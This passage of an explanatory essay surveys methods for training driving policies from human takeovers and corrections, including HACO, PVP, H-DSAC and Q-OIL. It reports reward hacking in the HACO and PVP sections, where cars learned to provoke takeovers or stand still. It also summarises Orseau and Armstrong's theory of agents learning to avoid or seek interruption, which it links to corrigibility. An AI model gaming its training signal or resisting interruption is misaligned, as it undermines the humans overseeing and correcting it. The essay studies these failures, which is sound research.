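where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are both 0.1. If the model gives the expert's steering command a probability of 0.1 and its own favourite 0.6, the loss is about 0.098. Training reduces it by making the expert's command more likely and the favourite less likely. Once the expert's command is the model's favourite, y⁺ and y⁻ are the same and the loss is zero.

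Plain imitation and the preference loss both make the expert's command more likely, but only the preference loss targets the model's most likely mistake. It stops having an effect as soon as the expert's command is slightly more likely than that mistake. It also doesn't account for severity, so steering slightly too wide and steering into a pedestrian produce the same loss if the probabilities are the same.

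Liu and colleagues tested the model on 220 simulated routes that it hadn't trained on. Success means completing a route on time without a violation, and the driving score also gives credit for partly completed routes. The first four rows of the table come from a comparison of the two stages, and the fifth shows the final model after several rounds.

| Training on takeover data | Driving score | Success rate |
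|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| DAgger stage only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preference stage only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Both stages | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| Both stages, repeated | 71.4 | 40.8% |
| The expert program itself | 96.3 | 83.5% |

The overall improvement is large, but Liu and colleagues' conclusion that both stages are necessary is less certain. The preference stage accounted for most of the increase in the success rate, and adding the DAgger stage raised it by only 1.7 percentage points, or about four routes. The driving score is better evidence for combining the two stages.

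Although the model drove better, its plans moved slightly further from recorded driving, from an average of 0.87 metres to 0.91.

Progress levelled off after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights but doesn't distinguish red from green. The model also tends to keep the car stationary after a stop, so they added a rule that applies the throttle for one second when the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any training on takeovers, this rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 29% to 14%, but the car committed more infractions.

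The car still needed the rule after training. The takeover conditions may be partly responsible, since a car standing still with its wheels straight is unlikely to trigger either of them. The expert would then never show it how to set off. A human driver would probably lose patience, take over and set off.

In other respects, a human would be a worse teacher than PDM-Lite. The program compares its own steering with the model's at every step, while a safety driver sees only what the car does and may look away. But PDM-Lite can react to things the car's cameras can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a van. The model would then learn to brake for no visible reason, or learn nothing from the correction.

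### Corrections from company fleets

Companies have corrections from real drivers, but in its 2019 account of how it used them, Wayve didn't measure how much they helped. The study of production cars by Ren and colleagues gives some idea, since copying the recorded driving directly brought less than half the improvement of their full method. As with the robot arms, much of the benefit depended on how the researchers used the corrections.

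## Learning from takeovers and corrections together

A car trained only on a takeover penalty can learn to stand still, while one trained only on corrections can keep drifting toward the kerb and recovering. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car on both signals with a method they call HACO, which uses no reward for progress, speed or safety. Their experiments also showed that combining the signals introduces a new danger, because the car can learn to provoke takeovers.

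### Two values in place of a reward

A person sits at a steering wheel with pedals and watches the car drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts. The person takes over by pressing a paddle beside the wheel, then drives until the danger has passed. At every step, the computer stores the situation s, the policy's command a_car and whether the human was in control. During a takeover, it also stores the human's command a_human, which controls the car.

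HACO learns two values from these records. The first, Q, takes the place of a value based on reward. Training adjusts it to reduce

I × (Q(s, a_car) − Q(s, a_human)) + (y − Q(s, a))²

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and a is the command the car obeyed. The first term gets smaller as Q rates the human's command further above the one it replaced. The second term spreads these ratings to other situations through the target

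y = γ × average of (Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′))

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is a command the policy might give there, and −α log π(a′) is the usual bonus for randomness. An ordinary critic would also add a reward to y, but HACO doesn't have one.

The second value, Q_int, is the expected cost of this takeover and later ones:

Q_int(s, a_car) = C + γ × average of Q_int(s′, a′)

The cost C applies only at the first step of a takeover and depends on how much the two commands differ:

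C = 1 − cos(a_car, a_human)

A command is two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine compares the directions of the two arrows. C is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Training then shifts the policy toward commands with a high Q and a low Q_int, again with a bonus for randomness.

Suppose the car is heading for a parked van. The policy commands the car to go straight on at half throttle, written as (0, 0.5). The human takes over, steers left and brakes, written as (−0.3, −0.4). The cosine similarity between the two commands is −0.8, so the penalty for the takeover is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. Training lowers Q for going straight on and raises it for the human's command. As the human steers round the van, each further step adds another pair of commands to compare but no further penalty.

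Both values also affect the command one step before the takeover. Suppose Q rates the human's command at 3 and the policy has learned to give it. With γ = 0.99 and no randomness bonus, the target for the earlier command is 2.97. If the policy would still drive at the van half the time, the expected takeover cost there is 0.9, and discounting reduces this to 0.89 for the earlier command. Approaching the van therefore gains value because a human has shown how to pass it, but this is offset while the car is still likely to need a takeover there.

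### Provoking takeovers and standing still

Li, Peng and Zhou tested the effect of removing one part of this scheme at a time. Because a person had to supervise every training run, they trained each altered version only once and the full method three times. No human was present during the tests.

| Version | Success rate | Safety violations per trip | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.79 | Usually reached its destination |
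| No takeover cost | 0.00 | 1.07 | Drove straight at the road edge |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 0.42 | Stayed where it started |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 0.40 | 0.87 | – |

Without a takeover cost, the car learned to head for the edge of the road so that the human would take over. The human then drove well, which raised Q, the estimated value of the car's actions. Li, Peng and Zhou explain that Q measures how well the car and the human drive together, so it can be high even if the car drives terribly by itself. In the test, nobody took over and the car drove off the road.

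This failure is the opposite of those in earlier sections, where a policy avoids takeovers without driving well. It would be easier to notice because the takeover rate would stay high, but more dangerous on a real road because the car would keep creating emergencies and relying on the driver to react.

The car stayed at its starting point when every takeover carried a constant cost of 1, an obvious remedy that resembles the penalty reward. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute this to late takeovers, which can penalise a sensible attempt to recover, as they can in RLIF. The car's average test return of 23, compared with 349 for the full method, suggests that it moved a little on some trips.

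The cosine cost makes late takeovers less harmful. Suppose the car is already steering left and braking, with action (−0.4, −0.3), when the human takes over and does nearly the same, (−0.3, −0.4). The cosine is 0.96, so the cost is only 0.04. Driving at the van still has a cost of 1.8, so the policy doesn't benefit from provoking a takeover.

The experiment doesn't show that the cosine itself was necessary. A constant penalty of 1 is also far larger than the cosine penalty whenever the two commands are similar, so it may have been too large, and a constant of 0.2 might have worked. The cosine penalty also compares only the direction of the commands. If the human brakes as hard as possible and the car brakes at a tenth of full force, the penalty is zero, and the car can learn to brake harder only from Q.

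The last row of the table shows that when the human took over less often and kept control for longer, the success rate fell by half. Li, Peng and Zhou point out that the cost then becomes sparse, since each takeover incurs it only once. HACO therefore worked best with a supervisor who intervened often and briefly, but safety drivers on public roads may not work that way.

### Fifty minutes of supervised driving

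Li, Peng and Zhou trained the full method on 50 simulated road scenes and tested it on 50 others. Training took 30,000 steps and about 50 minutes, and the human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The strongest ordinary baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, trained with a reward for progress and penalties for collisions.

| Driver or method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Test success | Safety violations per test trip |
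|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | – | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Human | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The soft actor-critic baseline had about 90 times as many safety violations in training as HACO, mostly because it trained for longer. Per 1,000 steps, it had 2.8 violations and HACO had 1.0. HACO's main achievement is therefore learning from so little driving. Supervising a car for 50 minutes is practical, whereas a million steps at the same rate would take about 28 hours. The trained policy was still far from safe, with about five times as many violations per trip as the human.

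HACO also worked in CARLA, where the policy learned from a top-down picture of the road. After 8,000 steps in one simulated town, it completed 35% of trips in another. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached the same rate after 500,000 steps.

One remaining flaw was that the trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions when they didn't need to. Li, Peng and Zhou put this down to the supervisors, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down. Q assigns higher values to whatever the human did, which was mostly braking. Nothing in the method rewards progress, so only a supervisor who took over from a slow car and sped up could correct the habit.

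### The theory of interruption

HACO's car drove at the road edge because takeovers had distorted its estimates. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied a related problem in theory, in which a learner has a correct reward for its task but a human sometimes overrides the learner's actions. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets outdoors, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

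They also give a numerical example in which one way of acting earns 1 point per step and another earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If a human interrupts the first with a probability of at least one half at every other step, and the learner earns nothing at an interrupted step, the first is worth at most 1.75 when the next step is one where it may be interrupted. A learner that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore chooses the second.

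Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the best policy for the uninterrupted task. It should not learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. MIRI, a research institute to which Armstrong belonged, links this to corrigibility in its post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Corrigibility is the problem of building AI systems that don't resist correction.

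Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates future reward. Suppose a car earns a reward of 5 at this step and its own best command at the next step is worth 40, but the driver overrides it with a stop worth 20. Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the best available command whether or not the car carried it out. With γ = 0.9, its target is 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the command the car followed, so its target is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. Sarsa therefore undervalues this road. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this by drawing the next command from its own policy instead of using the driver's.

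Off-policy learning isn't enough by itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, notes that the solution relies on the human overriding the learner's action instead of forcing it to stay where it is. The 2018 experiment by Kendall and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, but each takeover ended the episode and removed all later reward, so takeovers still lowered the car's value estimates, as the researchers intended.

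HACO is also off-policy, and its targets use the policy's own next command. It still fell into the trap because its only reward comes from the human's behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward that is independent of interruptions, and ask the learner to ignore them. A car that learns only from takeovers would learn nothing if it ignored them. Their theory is more useful for a car that already has a sound reward, such as one for route progress, and whose driver takes over only to keep it safe.

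Even then, real driving breaks several of the theory's assumptions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, but a car can't drive on from a serious crash. They also require the learner to try every command in every situation infinitely often, which a safety driver prevents.

To allow such trials, the learner must sometimes disregard an interruption. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong permit, the learner obeys with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, a car would disregard its driver about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share, but it only approaches zero as t grows, which no company could accept on a public road.

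The proofs also assume learners that store a separate value for each situation and command, whereas driving systems use neural networks that generalise between them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can always be made safe in this sense. They also warn that deleting interrupted stretches from the data is likely to introduce its own bias. This warning applies to Wayve's "undo" command, because if the team discarded every episode in which another driver needed the road, the car would seldom learn from such encounters.

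### Proxy Value Propagation

HACO's first value has no natural limit, because training can keep pushing the two ratings apart. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replaced the comparison with fixed targets. The team included all three of HACO's creators. At each step under human control, their method, PVP, reduces

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_car) + 1)²

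PVP gives the human's command a value near 1 and the overridden command a value near −1. A second term spreads these values to other steps, as in HACO, by pulling Q(s, a) toward γ times the highest value available in the next situation. PVP has no separate takeover cost.

Multiplying out the squares gives twice HACO's comparison, plus terms that keep the values from growing without limit. When Peng and colleagues used a version without those terms in CARLA, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

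A simpler method, tried before PVP, gave a reward of 1 for every step under human control. The policy learned to misbehave constantly to keep the human in control, as it did in HACO without a takeover cost. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step takeover would be worth 39.5 points, and the command that provoked it would gain 39.1 points from it. Under PVP, each of the human's commands has a value of about 1 however long the takeover lasts, so an earlier command can gain only about 0.99.

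In principle, a weaker form of the incentive remains. Values fall with distance from the nearest situation in which a human has driven, to 0.37 after 100 steps, so PVP slightly favours commands that soon lead to such situations. This does no harm if the car has learned to drive there as the human did. Peng and colleagues also advised participants to drive the first episode or two themselves, so human driving wasn't limited to emergencies.

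Half of every training batch comes from human-controlled steps, because the car otherwise forgot rare manoeuvres such as pulling away at the start. The policy also always outputs its best command, without added randomness, because participants found random movements tiring to supervise.

Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HACO in MetaDrive using three input devices. Each method trained for 40,000 steps.

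| Input device | HACO: success | HACO: human-controlled steps | PVP: success | PVP: human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.36 | 53% | 0.81 | 26% |
| Gamepad | 0.00 | 71% | 0.92 | 19% |
| Keyboard | 0.14 | 48% | 0.86 | 37% |

PVP did much better on every device, but the table also casts doubt on HACO. The original experiment used a steering wheel and reported a success rate of 0.83, more than twice the new figure. Peng and colleagues suggest that people push a gamepad's stick to its limits and that these extreme commands harm HACO, but this doesn't explain the drop with a wheel. Different settings may be part of the reason, since the new experiment used a learning rate three times as high and a batch one-eighth the size, and gave the comparison between commands a tenth of the weight. HACO's success may depend on careful tuning, or its original result may have been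 partly luck. PVP's figures are probably somewhat inflated too, because the researchers reported the best version of each policy found during training.

Five students, all licensed drivers with video game experience, also rated the methods they had supervised. The order of the experiments was random. The best score is 5, and a higher stress score means the person felt more relaxed.

| Method | Did what I intended | Learned and performed well | Stress |
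|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

With only five participants, the small difference in stress between PVP and Intervention Weighted Regression means little. HACO's low score matters more. A method that makes the car jitter can tire the supervisor, and a tired supervisor is likely to react late and correct badly, which makes the training data worse.

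Later work has reduced the human effort further. In a demonstration for *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person trained a MetaDrive car in under 12 minutes, driving about 1,800 of the 10,000 steps. The resulting policy succeeded more often than one trained with PVP for the same number of steps.

### H-DSAC on a real vehicle

Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on the Tianjin University campus using H-DSAC, a descendant of PVP. H-DSAC keeps the targets of 1 and −1 but estimates a range of possible values for each command, described by an average and a standard deviation. Training divides the error in the average by the square of the standard deviation, so confident mistakes get the strongest correction. If the human's command has an estimated average value of 0.2, the error is 0.8 because the target is 1. The correction is then proportional to 0.8 if the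 standard deviation is 1, and to 3.2 if it is 0.5.

Unlike PVP, H-DSAC keeps some randomness in the policy. Peng and colleagues had found that randomness cut PVP's success rate in CARLA from 73% to 20%, but it did no obvious harm to H-DSAC. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC succeeded on 83% of trips and PVP on 80%, a difference within the variation between runs. The difference in safety was clearer, with 0.31 collisions per trip for H-DSAC and 0.65 for PVP. Both needed about 15,000 steps of human driving.

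Training on the real vehicle began with a random policy. For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle moved erratically and the driver took over often. Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, the takeover rate fell as the vehicle learned to drive straight, though its speed still varied noticeably. The rate jumped when the vehicle began to meet traffic but was falling again by 60,000 steps. The vehicle eventually completed the route by itself.

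The takeover rate would have risen if the vehicle had learned to provoke takeovers, so H-DSAC seems to have avoided HACO's worst failure without a takeover penalty. The tests without takeovers are stronger evidence of this than the falling takeover rate, since drivers may also take over less as they come to trust the vehicle.

There is less evidence from the second route. Li and colleagues describe a few situations that the vehicle handled there, but don't report the number of trips, the distance driven or the takeover rate. The route was also on the same campus as the first. The policy didn't use camera images, so its input probably changed much less between roads than it would have for Wayve's car.

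### What later methods assume about the driver

HACO, PVP and H-DSAC all treat the human's command as the right one. Peng and colleagues state this assumption openly, along with another: that the human pays attention throughout training. They also derive a limit on how much undesired driving can occur during training:

discounted number of undesired steps ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

κ is the probability that, at a given step, the car does something undesired and the human lets it pass. ε is the probability that the human's own command is undesired, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. With κ and ε both at 0.001, ψ at 0.37 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.137. As the car improves and ψ approaches zero, it falls to 0.1, all of which comes from missed errors. A driver's attention therefore matters more than the driver's skill late in training, which is also when attention is hardest to keep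 up.

Methods from 2026 relax these assumptions. RIFT needs only a decision to stop the car, but relies on a prior policy for the rest. Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed for robot arms, assumes that corrections are useful but often poor. In their recordings, people's corrections were worse than their full demonstrations, and the trained policies often preferred better actions than the corrections in the same situations.

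Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as suggestions. It has an ordinary reward for completing the task and adds a bonus b to every step under human control. With a single critic, this bonus would spread back to the actions that caused the takeover, as in the failed experiment by Peng and colleagues. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns from the task reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

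reward + b + γ × (the first critic's value of the next situation)

The first critic is trained without the bonus, so the bonus can't propagate to earlier steps. With b = 1, each human step gains exactly 1 and the action before the takeover gains nothing. HACO uses a cost to offset the incentive to provoke takeovers, whereas Q-OIL keeps the bonus from creating that incentive. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. But Q-OIL needs a task reward, which brings back the problem of writing one for driving.

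Other researchers also use human guidance as a starting point. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) trains one policy from human guidance and another to maximise a reward, then switches between them according to its confidence in each. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses sparse, imperfect demonstrations early in training and allows more exploration later. After training in simulation, its policy ran on a real vehicle.

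Ren and colleagues, who worked with takeovers from production cars, instead question the driver's timing. Their scoring network learns to rate the driving in the six seconds before a takeover below the average of the alternatives. The driver's correction serves as a good example, and the alternatives also include copies of it that start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. When the researchers allowed only the half-second shift, the success rate in reconstructed scenes was 75.3%, compared with 81.5% for the full range. This suggests that many corrections came more than half a second late.

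They also account for needless takeovers by replacing the recorded driving with an alternative only if the alternative scores clearly higher, which happened in 34% of the cases they sampled from those six seconds. With looser rules the share rose to 78%, but the success rate fell by about two percentage points. All the training used stored recordings, so the policy could not influence a driver while it was learning. It could do so only after the company had installed the new version and begun to collect takeovers from it.

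The driver's attention is the hardest assumption to drop. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, add automatic warnings to a task reward and a penalty for takeovers. Their system, RAIL, checks whether the car is following its planned curve, how soon it might hit something and whether its laser scanner readings look abnormal. It combines these three signals into a risk score:

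risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

Each r is a signal between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. When the score is high, RAIL blends the policy's command with a safer one, such as braking or a speed limit. The researchers say that a single strong signal can raise the score. But with equal weights, an imminent collision alone would raise it only to 0.33, so whether one signal triggers the blending depends on the weights and the threshold.

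In MetaDrive, RAIL succeeded on 85% of trips and had 29 safety violations in training, close to HACO's original 83% and 30. RAIL was designed partly to handle cyberattacks, where its advantage may be greater. It still depends on the driver to notice danger, because it learns which safety response to use by counting a response as successful if no takeover follows within a set time. A driver who overlooks a danger can therefore teach it to prefer the wrong response.
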